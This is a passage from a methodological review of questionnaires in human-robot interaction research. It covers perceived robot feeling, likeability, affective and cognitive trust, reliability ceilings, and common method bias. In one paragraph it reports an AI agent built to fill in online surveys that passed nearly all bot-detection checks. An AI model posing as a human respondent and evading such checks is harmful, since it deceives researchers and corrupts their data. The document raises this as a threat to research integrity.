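Ladak and colleagues report a reliability (alpha) of .97 for their two experience items, but the items could be much less consistent among people who all rate the same robot. They seem to have calculated alpha from ratings of all 26 entities, and almost any two questions about feeling will get higher ratings for people than for plates, which raises alpha.

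### What a high rating can mean

Some people who give a high rating sincerely believe that the robot feels. Others are using a figure of speech, as a driver does when he says that his car hates cold mornings. He would deny that the car suffers, but he might still tick 5 for "the car can feel discomfort" if a questionnaire gave him no other way to describe its behaviour.

People can also rate a robot highly because its face or body is expressive. Ladak and colleagues suggest that Jennie scored highest because it looks lifelike and has a social purpose. iCub's happy mouth may have raised its ratings in the same way, without viewers forming any belief about its inner life.

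Banks and Li describe research showing the opposite mismatch, in which people follow social habits with machines, such as politeness, while denying that the machines have minds. Someone who thanks a robot may still rate its capacity to feel at 1, so observing friendly behaviour towards a robot is a poor substitute for asking people about its mind.

Researchers could separate some of these cases by asking people, after the ratings, whether the robot really feels anything (yes, no or not sure) and inviting them to explain their answer. They could also compare ratings for different feelings. People who sincerely believe that iCub can feel should give higher ratings for pain and fear as well as joy, whereas people responding to a smiling mouth should give higher ratings mainly for joy. To test the effect of the face directly, researchers would have to show different faces to different people.

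These ratings measure what people think about a robot and are not evidence that it feels anything. People had little to go on: a photo, a caption, 15 minutes of chat or a video. iCub's happy mouth only displayed the network's confidence. If the team had reversed the rule, so that the mouth looked happy when the network was unsure, viewers would have seen just as much joy. Low ratings don't show that a robot lacks feelings either. If a machine could feel but looked like a plain metal box, people would probably rate its capacity to feel near zero. Anyone who wants to know whether a robot feels has to study how it works and decide what feeling requires, which is a hard problem.

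### Perceived experience and moral consideration

Perceived experience still matters because it is related to how people think they should treat something. Two of the personal judgments in the original surveys were about morality. Respondents chose which of two characters they would find it more painful to harm, and which would deserve more punishment for causing a person's death.

| Judgment | Correlation with experience | Correlation with agency |
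|---|---|---|
| Painful to harm | .85 | .26 |
| Deserves punishment | .22 | .82 |

Gray and colleagues connected this with an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. On their account, people hold those with agency responsible for what they do, and see those with experience as deserving protection. A baby is the clearest case of a character with experience but little agency. These correlations again compare characters, so they don't show whether someone who sees more feeling in iCub would be more reluctant to harm it.

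Ladak and colleagues come closer to answering that, because each participant rated several AI systems on every measure. They measured moral consideration by how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Ratings of experience predicted moral consideration more than twice as strongly as ratings of agency did. But people gave the AI systems more moral consideration than the experience ratings would suggest. Roomba averaged 18.41 out of 100 for moral consideration against 4.86 for experience, and Jennie 35.92 against 16.87. A river received more moral consideration than any of the 14 systems, even though people thought Jennie was slightly more able to feel than a river. People evidently have other reasons for thinking a thing deserves care, such as its value to others.

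If an expressive face makes people attribute more feeling to a robot, they may also hesitate more before switching it off or sending it somewhere dangerous. A designer may or may not want this effect. Whether people would be right to hesitate depends on whether the robot has feelings or matters morally for some other reason, and the ratings can't establish either.

### Three ways to ask about likeability

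The Godspeed questionnaires (Bartneck and colleagues, 2009) are among the most common in human-robot interaction. They cover five impressions of a robot, including likeability. Another option is the 11-item psychology scale in Reysen's *Construction of a New Scale* (2005), but the iCub team used neither instrument.

| Scale | Items | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Godspeed likeability | dislike–like, unfriendly–friendly, unkind–kind, unpleasant–pleasant, awful–nice | Five points between two opposites |
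| Reysen | friendly; likeable; warm; approachable; would ask for advice; would like as a coworker; as a roommate; as a friend; physically attractive; similar to me; knowledgeable | Agreement from 1 to 7 |
| Bečková and colleagues | Adapted, with no wording in the questionnaire section or appendices | Seven points |

The Godspeed items are short and make sense for a robot. Their main weakness is that they are near-synonyms, so a high alpha is almost guaranteed and isn't very informative.

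Reysen developed the longer scale with 150 students, who watched short videos of people reading from a children's story. The alphas were .90 and .91. Several of the items are awkward for robots. Few people have a view on whether they would like iCub as a roommate, for example, or on whether it is physically attractive. Other items measure something besides likeability. "Knowledgeable" is about competence, and asking someone for advice is a sign of trust. If a study correlates likeability with trust, the advice item will raise the correlation because it partly measures trust.

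Some of the readers in these videos laughed, either because they had seen a funny picture or because the researcher had told them to fake it. Students rated both groups as more likeable than readers who didn't laugh. A cheerful expression can thus make someone more likeable even if it is faked, and a happy mouth on a robot such as iCub probably has a similar effect.

The iCub items are the hardest to assess. The team cites *Sexualized Victims of Stranger Harassment and Victim Blaming* for them, but that article's method includes no likeability measure. The team may have adapted an unreported item or cited the wrong article. Either way, the correlation between likeability and satisfaction with the face depends on a measure that other researchers could not repeat from the iCub paper.

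### Likeability and warmth

In theory, warmth is a judgment about the robot's intentions, such as whether it seems kind and well-meaning, while likeability is the rater's own reaction to the robot. The two can differ. A shop robot that greets every customer with the same eager cheerfulness might seem warm and still annoy people, and many people are fond of the grumpy robots in films.

The questionnaires barely separate likeability from warmth. "Friendly" is a Godspeed likeability item, and Reysen's scale includes both "warm" and "friendly". In 2024, Koch and colleagues validated a short measure of how people evaluate one another that uses the same two words for friendliness, which other researchers would call warmth.

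Warmth and likeability don't separate in Reysen's data either. All 11 items formed a single factor, on which "warm" loaded at .71 to .77 and "likeable" at .77 to .85, depending on whether the reader laughed. Reysen also describes an earlier study by Chaiken and Eagly, in which "warm" and "likable" grouped together, separately from "competent" and "intelligent". People seem to distinguish a pleasant person from a capable one much more readily than a warm person from a likeable one. This may be partly due to the halo effect, in which one favourable impression of someone raises their ratings on everything else.

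The 21 viewers of iCub rated both its warmth and its likeability. However, Bečková and colleagues list likeability but not warmth among the scales they correlated with satisfaction, so we can't tell from the preprint whether the link with the face was specific to liking. In the 60-person study, the team put both ratings into the same statistical models of trust. Warmth predicted affective and cognitive trust, but likeability did not significantly predict either. This suggests that the two scales were not interchangeable. It isn't strong evidence that they measure different things, because when two similar ratings are in one model, a small difference in how well they predict trust can make one significant and the other not.

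### Choosing and reporting items

A reasonable short set of items for perceived experience would be pain, fear, pleasure and joy, with results for joy reported separately. Consciousness, pride and embarrassment are poor choices because they reflect agency almost as much as experience. Two or three agency items, such as planning and self-control, would also be useful. If satisfaction correlates just as strongly with those, viewers who liked the explanations probably rated the robot's mind more highly in general. Anyone who needs finer distinctions can use Malle's 20-item measure, which gives scores for either three or five dimensions and would take each participant a minute or two longer.

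Citing Gray and colleagues doesn't tell readers what participants saw, because a study with one robot has to adapt the original question. That question was which of two characters was more capable of something, and it has to become a statement or a rating. The wording matters, since "iCub can feel pain" may get different answers from "iCub seems able to feel pain". The second version invites people to describe appearances, so it should produce higher ratings and less of a floor effect, but it makes it harder to know whether anyone believes the robot can feel pain. Gray and colleagues' phrase "physical or emotional pain" is also a problem when the target is a robot, because a single answer has to cover both kinds. Someone might think that a robot with touch sensors can register damage but can't be sad.

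The Godspeed items are the safer choice for measuring likeability. A study that also measures warmth should leave out "friendly", or report the results with and without it. Three of Reysen's items ("likeable", "approachable" and "would like to be friends with") could serve as a check, though the last may sound odd to people who have only watched a video.

The report should include the exact wording of every item in the language that participants read, the answer labels, and the order of the questions. For perceived experience, readers need to know what share of participants chose the lowest answer on every item, in addition to the mean and standard deviation. Ideally, the report would also include a plot with one dot per person. If two-thirds of the dots lie along the bottom edge, it makes sense to add a simpler comparison between participants who credited the robot with no feeling and those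 who credited it with some.

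## Measuring affective trust

In the 21-person iCub study, affective trust did not correlate with satisfaction in any channel. Perhaps the two are unrelated, but the questionnaire may also have contributed to this result. Scales of affective trust come from research on people who work together, and some of their items make little sense for a robot the respondent has only seen in a video.

### Trust between colleagues

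McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, surveyed 194 managers and professionals about colleagues from other departments. McAllister distinguished cognition-based from affect-based trust, terms that robot researchers usually shorten to cognitive and affective trust. Affective trust between colleagues rests on an emotional bond in which both people care about each other's welfare.

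McAllister wrote 48 statements, drawing on earlier scales, and had 11 researchers sort them into cognitive and affective trust. Twenty were unambiguous, and 11 of these remained after a trial with business students. Six measure cognitive trust, for example whether a colleague's track record gives any reason to doubt their competence, and the other five measure affective trust. Cronbach's alpha was .91 for the cognitive scale and .89 for the affective scale.

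The cognitive and affective trust scores correlated at .63, so they overlap a good deal, but they differed in what they were most strongly related to. Supervisors' ratings of the colleague's performance correlated .40 with cognitive trust and .18 with affective trust, while the colleague's own reports of how often the two were in contact correlated .19 with cognitive trust and .39 with affective trust. The person rating trust supplied neither measure, so the correlations can't come from one person rating everything generously. McAllister had expected contact to be linked to affective trust, because affective trust depends on judging someone's motives, and people need to see a lot of someone to do that.

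Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022) found in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* that 86% of 184 studies used McAllister's scale or a version of it, sometimes with added items. They also asked 31 experts whether each item was about a feeling, a thought or something else.

| Affective trust item (shortened) | Feeling | Thought | Something else |
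|---|---|---|---|
| We would both feel a loss if one of us moved | 25 | 4 | 2 |
| We can both share ideas, feelings and hopes | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| We have both invested emotionally | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| This person would respond caringly to my problems | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| I can talk freely about difficulties at work | 3 | 7 | 21 |

Only the item about loss was clearly about a feeling. Overall, 43% of the experts' answers were "feeling", 23% "thought" and 34% something else. (The article gives the last figure as 26%, which doesn't match its item counts.) The item closest to the idea of being cared for did badly because expecting someone to respond kindly is a prediction about their behaviour, which one can make without feeling anything.

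Legood and colleagues then pooled 106 studies. After correcting for random error, they found that affective and cognitive trust correlated at .69 for co-workers and .77 for leaders. The two also had similar correlations with job satisfaction, performance and other outcomes. They concluded that the two are too similar to treat as distinct, and that the affective items mostly measure what people think of the relationship. This may go slightly too far, since a model with two kinds of trust fitted the data better than a model with one in most of the few studies that compared them. But the criticism is more serious for robots, because someone who has watched iCub for a few minutes has no relationship with it to assess.

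### Rewording the items for a robot

In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Understanding The Development of Human Trust in Social Robots*, Ning (2025) had 40 people talk to a social robot called Navel about personal concerns, using symbolic cards as prompts. Ning took the trust items from McAllister and a related scale and, following earlier robot studies, replaced "this person" with "Navel" and "work" with "interact".

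Some items still work well. For example, participants could see whether Navel displayed "a warm and caring attitude". The new item about loss is arguably better than the original, because it covers only the participant's own loss and not what the other party would feel.

Other items became strange. Participants had to say whether most people, even those unfamiliar with Navel, trust and respect it, which they could hardly have known. They also had to say whether they and Navel had "both made considerable emotional investments". Someone who felt very comfortable with Navel might still disagree with this because she doesn't think a robot can invest emotionally in anything.

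Ning had planned to measure trust before the first conversation too, but dropped this rating because most items did not apply to a robot people had not yet dealt with. The iCub viewers' situation was similar even after the video, since they had only watched other people talk to the robot.

The iCub team took its trust items from Bernotat and colleagues' study of first impressions, which suits a video study better than a scale about long-standing colleagues. However, first impressions can depend on superficial features that have no bearing on how well a robot will treat people. In related work on body shape, participants showed more affective trust towards a robot with a female torso than towards one with a male torso.

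### What "it cares about me" can mean

A patient who agrees that a care robot cares about her may believe that it feels concern for her. Her answer then depends on how much capacity to feel she thinks the robot has, and affective trust will correlate with perceived experience partly because the two questionnaires measure the same thing. But she may mean only that the robot behaves in a caring way, that she trusts the hospital to choose robots that look after people, or that she feels at ease when the robot is in the room.

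A researcher can separate these meanings with differently worded items: "the robot cares about me", "the robot acts in a caring way", "the people responsible for this robot care about me" and "I feel comfortable with this robot". Only the last is directly about a feeling. It is probably the best single item for a study of affective trust, and it makes sense to someone who has only seen a video.

Ning's participants gave mixed reasons for their ratings. Some credited Navel with being caring and not judging them. Others trusted it less because its voice sounded unnatural, it interrupted them, or it made no emotional investment of its own. Two people found its constant positivity worrying.

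Some behaviour raises affective trust even though it tells people little about how a robot will treat them. In the doctoral thesis *Trust in Robots*, Anzabi (2024) found that a robot that listened with empathy gained more affective trust than robots that listened in other ways. A robot that told a happy story about its past also gained more affective trust than one that told no story, but a sad story did not help. The happy story also produced higher cognitive trust than the sad one, although both were scripted and neither was evidence of competence. People may therefore judge a robot partly by its apparent mood.

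### Comparing the questionnaires

By 2021, reviewers had counted 30 scales for trust in technology, plus many single questions. Three of the scales are common in work on robots and AI. The oldest is the Trust in Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). The Trust Perception Scale is specific to robots and has a 14-item short version. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust covers moral qualities as well as performance.

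| Questionnaire | What people rate | How researchers built it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister's items, reworded | Closeness and care; competence and dependability | For colleagues, with help from expert judges | People who have no relationship with the robot |
| Trust in Automation | Twelve statements about a system, some of them about distrust | From people's ratings of words related to trust and distrust | Care and comfort |
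| Trust Perception Scale, short version | How much of the time the robot would, for example, act consistently or malfunction | As a shorter form of a longer robot scale, for repeated use | A separate score for affective trust |
| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | How reliable, competent, ethical, transparent and benevolent the robot is | From people's judgments of which words go with which kind of trust | The rater's own feelings |

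None of the three general scales measures affective trust directly. Benevolence comes closest, but it is a judgment about the robot's intentions, so a person may consider a robot well-meaning and still feel tense when it reaches for her arm.

The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust usefully lets people answer "not applicable". In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave it to 36 participants after each of three tasks with a robot that made mistakes, such as sweeping a row of blocks off the table. Without the "not applicable" option, someone who thinks a robot arm can't be benevolent would still have to rate its benevolence. She would look hostile to the robot if she chose 1 and undecided if she chose 4, though she is neither. If many people choose "not applicable", the average describes only those willing to judge the robot in moral terms, so a study should report how many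 chose it.

Newer scales for AI sometimes include an affective part. One scale, for trust in AI-generated health advice, is based on theories that divide trust into cognitive and affective components. Its items were tested with ten experts, 30 lay people and 385 further participants, which is more thorough than most. But because the items are about advice, researchers studying a robot in a corridor will have to reword them and test them again.

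Independent tests have mostly examined the general scales. In one, the Trust in Automation scale reached acceptable quality only after the researchers removed two items and scored trust and distrust separately. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger test of the same scale and a newer trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues, in a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 people. The version published the following year, *To Trust or Distrust AI*, concentrates on the older scale because it is the scale AI researchers use most.

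Scoring trust and distrust separately matters in practice because a person can feel both. A hospital visitor may trust a delivery robot to find the right ward and also be wary of its camera. If researchers reverse the distrust items and add all the items together, her score falls in the middle of the scale, like that of someone who has no opinion about the robot.

We learn little about affective trust in robots from these tests, because neither of the scales they cover scores it separately. Researchers who reword McAllister's items therefore can't rely on his 1995 alphas. Ning's 40 participants are also too few to show whether the reworded items still form two groups.

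### Stated trust and reliance

*Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) describes two traditions in trust research. One studies choices, such as whether to cooperate in a game, and the other studies expectations, feelings and intentions. Questionnaires belong to the second tradition, but people who use their results often want to know about choices, such as whether someone will rely on a robot by acting on what it says or leaving a task to it.

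People's trust in a robot can differ from how much they rely on it. A warehouse worker may say he trusts a robot but still count every box it brings. A nurse who doesn't trust a robot may let it carry blood samples because nobody else is free.

Trust is warranted when it matches what the robot can do, so more trust is not always better. Doebler (2024) argued in a conference talk that a moderately reliable system deserves less trust than a highly reliable one. People who trust a robot too much accept its mistakes, and people who trust it too little waste time checking good work or stop using the robot.

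Affective trust may be especially hard to keep in line with a robot's performance. McAllister describes how people who are convinced that a colleague cares about them may explain away that colleague's failures, so that their affective trust outlasts the evidence it was based on. If the same happens with robots, people could keep trusting a friendly robot that navigates poorly for longer than they should. Designers should therefore not treat a high affective trust score as a success in itself.

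In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had thirty people work with a four-legged robot that fetched bricks for them in one task and counted bricks in another. Participants repeatedly rated their trust on the 14-item Trust Perception Scale and chose whether to give the robot the job again. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

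Trust ratings fell sharply after the robot failed. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was on items about interaction and communication, while ratings of competence recovered only partly. This is fairly sensible, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will do better next time. But anyone who saw only the total score might think that participants were regaining confidence in the robot's work. Whether participants chose to give the robot the job again is a more direct test of that confidence, although Naderi and colleagues treated it as a secondary check.

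*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared two versions of a small robot that helped people solve a puzzle. One offered encouragement and help when it detected frustration or hesitation, and the other mostly answered questions. When communication worked, people trusted the responsive version more, but they did not perform reliably better on the tasks with it. This was a small pilot, and because some people dropped out, the assignment to groups was not fully random. Still, the result fits what Buçinca and colleagues found, that ratings of trust did not predict how well people made decisions with an AI system's help.

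The puzzle also illustrates why a study can measure reliance only if people have a real alternative. In the first task, only the robot had the information that people needed, so talking to it was not a sign of trust. In the second, they could ask for help or work alone.

It matters when people rely on the robot, not just how often. In the made-up example below, a robot gives advice 20 times and is right 16 times.

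| User | Followed when right (of 16) | Followed when wrong (of 4) | Followed in total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ben | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| Carla | 12 | 4 | 16 |

The robot is right 80% of the time, and Ben and Carla each follow its advice 80% of the time. But Ben catches three of its four mistakes, while Carla catches none and rejects four pieces of good advice. Their overall rates of reliance would make them look identical. Researchers therefore need to include some wrong advice and report reliance on correct and wrong advice separately.

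### How trust changes over repeated meetings

Lewicki and colleagues note that most studies of trust measure it only once. This is a particular problem for affective trust, because theories of human relationships usually assume that it grows more slowly than cognitive trust.

Ning tested this with three conversations of four to five minutes each, all in one visit. Navel was friendly to half the participants, used their names and remembered earlier conversations. With the others, it was neutral and remembered nothing.

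| Mean rating (1 to 7) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, everyone | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
| Affective trust, everyone | 4.51 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Affective trust, friendly Navel | 4.85 | 5.24 | 5.12 |
| Affective trust, neutral Navel | 4.18 | 4.29 | 4.60 |

Affective trust rose significantly between the first and third rounds (p = .010), while cognitive trust did not change significantly. Ning interprets this as support for affective trust developing more slowly. That support is limited because Ning analysed the two separately and did not test whether one grew more than the other. Affective trust was also slightly higher than cognitive trust from the start, but the two were measured with different items, so their averages are not strictly comparable.

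The results show that the measured difference in affective trust can depend on when researchers ask. The friendly robot scored higher by 0.67 points after the first round, 0.95 after the second and 0.52 after the third. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the difference between the groups did not change significantly over time. Participants also became more certain of their answers, with average certainty rising from 74% to 82% for cognitive trust and from 80% to 85% for affective trust.

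Research on people gives conflicting evidence about which kind of trust comes first. Legood and colleagues describe a study of new teams in which affective and cognitive trust formed a single dimension three weeks after the teams started, but two dimensions five weeks later. In a simulated negotiation, however, affective trust formed faster than cognitive trust. If the first pattern holds for robots, people who have just seen a robot for the first time may have only a general impression of it, and a questionnaire's separate scores for affective and cognitive trust would both measure that impression.

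A single rating after a video also can't show how viewers' trust changed when something went wrong. Their trust may have dropped after iCub's two mistakes and then recovered, or it may have hardly changed. The viewers also didn't interact with the robot themselves, so they never had to repeat a question it had misheard. This matters because, in Heron and Lau's pilot, affective trust was more sensitive to breakdowns in communication than judgments of reliability were.

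### A minimum set of measures

A study of explanations and affective trust doesn't need every scale in the literature, but it should include at least the following:

- **Three or four affective trust items**, with a "not applicable" option. They should ask about the person's own comfort and the robot's visible behaviour, for example "I feel comfortable with this robot" and "the robot acts in a caring way". These make sense to someone who doesn't believe that robots have feelings. Items about shared hopes or mutual investment are better left for studies in which people meet the robot many times.
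- **A short measure of cognitive trust**, such as the reliability and competence items of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. Without it, a correlation between satisfaction and affective trust could simply reflect trust in general.
- **One question about distrust**, such as whether anything about the robot makes the person wary, because a moderate trust score can hide a specific worry.
- **An estimate of the robot's accuracy.** Viewers of iCub could say how many of the next ten remarks it would assign to the right person. Researchers can compare the answer with the robot's actual record, which no agreement scale allows, and the question works even after a video.
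- **At least one choice to rely on the robot or not**, including cases where it is wrong. In a video study, viewers could see iCub's decision and choose whether to accept it or give their own answer, with a small bonus for being right.
- **More than one rating.** In a video study, people can answer two of the trust items after each scene, with a mistake in one of the middle scenes. If people meet the robot in person, the researchers should repeat the full set on a later day, since three conversations in one afternoon are still a first meeting.

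## Checking that the questionnaires measure different things

A correlation between satisfaction and trust is only informative if the two questionnaires measure different things. If they measure the same thing, their scores will correlate for that reason alone. Evidence that questionnaires measure different things is called discriminant validity. A recent study of a robot guide dog shows why it matters, because the study's satisfaction and trust scores were almost interchangeable.

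### A correlation of .949

Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested a four-legged robot that leads people along a corridor and explains its movements aloud in short phrases such as "Chair on left, moving right". Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person held the robot's harness for six walks, two in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the robot commented on obstacles every three seconds. In the second, it also drew on its planned route, so it could announce turns. In the third, it had the same kinds of information as in the second but spoke every two seconds.

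After every walk, participants rated 14 statements about their trust in the robot and 7 about its explanations, all on five-point scales. The two scores correlated at .949, and the correlation was similarly strong within each condition. Young and colleagues concluded that satisfaction and trust are closely linked, and that better explanations are critical for increasing trust in assistive robots.

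Some of this link is probably real, because participants said they trusted the robot more when it announced a movement and then made it. The robot sometimes announced turns that weren't there, and some people bumped into walls or support beams that it failed to detect, so a bad walk could easily lower both scores. People in eye masks also had little to judge the robot by except the pull of the harness and what it said.

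Even so, a correlation of .949 is very high. If the satisfaction scale has the alpha of .86 that Hoffman and colleagues report, scores from its two halves would correlate at only about .75. Satisfaction and trust correlated more strongly in the guide-robot study than two halves of the same questionnaire normally would.

### Similar questions in both questionnaires

Young and colleagues adapted their items from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the short form of the Trust Perception Scale. The HRI Scale Database's entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists 11 of the 14 short-form items, because the original paper does not identify the other three. Four of the 11 are about communication: how often the robot provides appropriate information, provides feedback, communicates with people and is unresponsive.

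The table pairs items from the two original scales. The last column gives an event or impression that could decide both answers.

| Satisfaction: the explanation... | Trust: the robot... | What could decide both |
|---|---|---|
| has sufficient detail; seems complete | provides appropriate information | Whether the robot mentioned the chair |
| is useful to my goals | meets the needs of the task | Whether the walk went smoothly |
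| shows me how accurate the system is | is reliable | Whether the announced turns were there |
| lets me judge when to trust the system | is dependable | Whether it felt safe to follow the robot |

The guide-robot study seems to have used the seven-item journal version of the satisfaction scale, so it probably did not include the last item. Newen and colleagues included a version of that item, about how trustworthy the system is. They also reworded their trust questionnaire to be about the explanation, with items such as "I can trust this explanation", so both questionnaires measured opinions of the explanation.

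Overlapping items alone can't account for a correlation of .949. Suppose four of the 14 trust items measured satisfaction and the other ten were unrelated to it. If items on the same topic correlated at .60, the two total scores would correlate at about .34.

The overlap may matter more for the comparison between conditions. When Young and colleagues analysed the items one by one, only two trust items, "appropriate information" and "unresponsive", differed significantly across the three conditions. Both are about communication, so the differences in trust may have come largely from people rating the explanations a second time. Recalculating the results without the four communication items would be an easy check.

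A total trust score can also hide differences between its parts, as it did after the robot's apology in the study by Naderi and colleagues. Correlating satisfaction with each group of items separately would be more informative.

### How high a correlation can go

Random error limits how strongly two scores can correlate. Each score is a true value plus some error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't affect how far the two scores vary together (their covariance), but they do make each score more spread out. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the extra spread lowers it. Expressed in terms of the two reliabilities, the formula is:

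observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of satisfaction × reliability of trust)

The true correlation can't be higher than 1, so the square root is the ceiling. With the reliabilities of .746 and .729 that Newen and colleagues report, it is √(.746 × .729), or about .74. (They also give .788 for the trust items in another part of the paper, which would raise the ceiling to .77.) Other published reliabilities allow somewhat more:

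| Source of the reliabilities | Satisfaction | Trust | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newen and colleagues | .746 | .729 | .74 |
| *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* | .86 | .83 | .84 |
| Hoffman and colleagues for satisfaction, Heron and Lau for trust | .86 | .89 | .87 |

For the correlation to reach .949, the reliabilities of the two scales would have to multiply to at least .90, for example .95 each. If the trust scale had the reliability of .89 that Heron and Lau found for their adapted version, the satisfaction scale would need a reliability of 1.01, which is impossible. Young and colleagues report no reliabilities, so readers can't tell how close the product for their scales came to .90.

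The correlation of .949 could exceed these ceilings by chance, since with only 12 people its 95% confidence interval runs from about .82 to .99. It could also exceed them if each person's score was an average over six walks. Averaging would have cancelled out much of the random error, so even scales like those of Newen and colleagues could have a ceiling of about .94. But a correlation right at the ceiling still implies that true satisfaction and true trust put people in almost exactly the same order, which would mean that both questionnaires measured the same judgment.

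The remaining possibility is that the errors were shared. Correlated errors add a second term to the formula:

correlation between the errors × √((1 − reliability of satisfaction) × (1 − reliability of trust))

With reliabilities of .746 and .729, correlated errors can add at most .26 to the correlation between the questionnaires. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the errors would have to correlate at about .81 to raise the observed correlation from .74 to .949.

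Generous rating is harder to detect because it affects every item in the same direction, so it counts as reliable variation in alpha rather than as error. It can raise both the reliability of the two questionnaires and the correlation between them, so a high alpha does not rule it out.

### Where shared errors come from

Common method bias is correlation that arises because the same person answers both questionnaires in the same format in one sitting. It has several causes, which show up differently in the data.

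| Cause | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Someone who likes the robot overall rates everything about it highly | Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as its voice and its choice of route, correlate |
| Yes-saying | Someone tends to agree with any statement | The same person agrees that the robot is reliable and that it is unresponsive |
| Mood | Bumping into a beam annoys someone, who marks everything down | One person's scores rise and fall together, even on things that stayed the same |
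| Wish to please | A participant is kind to a robot that the experimenter built | Ratings are higher face to face than in an anonymous questionnaire |
| Question order | Someone who has just praised the robot's information praises its detail to be consistent | The correlation changes when the order changes |

Domnich and colleagues found signs of general rating habits in their study of 30 explanations. Some people rated most explanations high, and others rated most of them low. Explanations that scored well on one quality usually scored well on the others, partly because some explanations really were better. But when people rated the same explanations differently, the differences must come from the raters.

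A general rating habit, such as scoring everything generously, should raise nearly all the correlations in a study, so it can be tested for. In the 21-person iCub study, satisfaction correlated significantly with likeability for the face but not for the speech or the screens. Generous raters would presumably have rated all three highly, so rating habits alone explain this result poorly. A halo effect from the smiling face is still possible.

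### Careless and machine-generated answers

People who don't read the questions can also create a correlation. Suppose that 90 attentive viewers rate their satisfaction and trust on 7-point scales, and the two ratings are uncorrelated. Each has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. Another ten people answer 4 to every question. Across all 100 people, the two scores correlate at about .29, because the careless ten score lower than the others on average on both scales.

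Long runs of identical answers and very short completion times are typical signs of carelessness. Many studies also use attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular answer. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* excluded 26 of 192 people for failing at least one. Domnich and colleagues were more lenient and removed ten people who failed three or more criteria, which included response times as well as attention checks. One argument for leniency, made by a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, is that even people who are trying hard have momentary lapses, and one lapse doesn't make all their answers worthless.

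Answers from AI are a newer problem for studies that recruit online. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys by itself. It passed 99.8% of the quality checks in 6,000 trials, including logic puzzles and questions meant to expose machines. An agent like this would probably give coherent answers, pairing high trust with high satisfaction, which would raise both the alphas and the correlation.

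Such agents can pass as people, but a newer study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that they were not yet taking surveys in large numbers. Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants and has an interest in the answer. However, Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who has studied the integrity of survey data, called the analysis rigorous. Pinzón sees a broader problem in coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models to write their answers.

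None of this affects the guide-robot study, because its participants were in the corridor holding the harness. It matters more for online studies in which people watch a video of a robot. Those studies could ask about a detail visible only in the video, though this check may also stop working as AI agents get better at watching videos.

### How large the bias usually is

Researchers disagree about how much common method bias matters. Some worry that many modest correlations in questionnaire research are due in good part to rating habits. Others think this worry is exaggerated, because random error lowers correlations and may cancel out the bias.

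Both can be right. Suppose that 70% of the variance in each score reflects what the questionnaire is meant to measure, 10% a shared habit of rating generously, and 20% random error. If the true correlation is .50, the observed one is .45 (.70 × .50 + .10), which is slightly too low. If the true correlation is zero, the observed one is .10, which could easily be statistically significant in a large study. The bias is most misleading when the true correlation is weak. With the same percentages, even a perfect true correlation would give only .80, so a bias of this size would not explain a correlation of .949.

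Many studies rely on Harman's single-factor test. Researchers put all the items into one factor analysis and conclude that bias is not a serious problem if the first factor accounts for less than half of the variance. It accounted for 28.4% in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) and 31.4% in *Beyond Adoption Intention* (2026), and both papers drew that conclusion. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports 37% but calls such tests suggestive rather than definitive. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) reports 40.23% and acknowledges that the test has known limitations and can't entirely rule out the bias.

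The more cautious papers are right. If a habit in how people answer accounted for 20% of the variance in every item, the data would still pass the test easily, yet the habit would produce a correlation of at least .20 between two otherwise unrelated scales. A high result would be just as hard to interpret, because the first factor would also be large if satisfaction and trust really were closely related.

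Another common check measures how well each score can be predicted from the other scores in the study. The usual limit is a variance inflation factor of 3.3, which still allows two scores to correlate at .83. *AI Identity, Empowerment, and Mindfulness in Mitigating Unethical AI Use* (2025) added a marker variable, a measure that should be unrelated to the others. For example, if people's trust in a robot correlates with how much they like the colour blue, rating habits are a likely reason. But such a marker won't detect a halo effect that is specific to the robot.

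### A study that ran the checks

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, in which 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of fake reviews, tested its scales more thoroughly. All six were reliable enough, with alphas from .71 to .88. The study then used a joint factor analysis, which assigns each item to the scale it belongs to and estimates how strongly the scales correlate once random error is removed.

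Satisfaction and trust correlated at .95, which means the two scales shared 90% of their variance (.95² = .90). The satisfaction scale explained an average of 75% of the variance in its own items, and the trust scale explained 71%. Under the Fornell–Larcker criterion, a scale should share more variance with its own items than with another scale, so satisfaction and trust failed the test.

| Satisfaction compared with | Correlation | Variance in common | Variance in own items (lower of the two scales) | Result |
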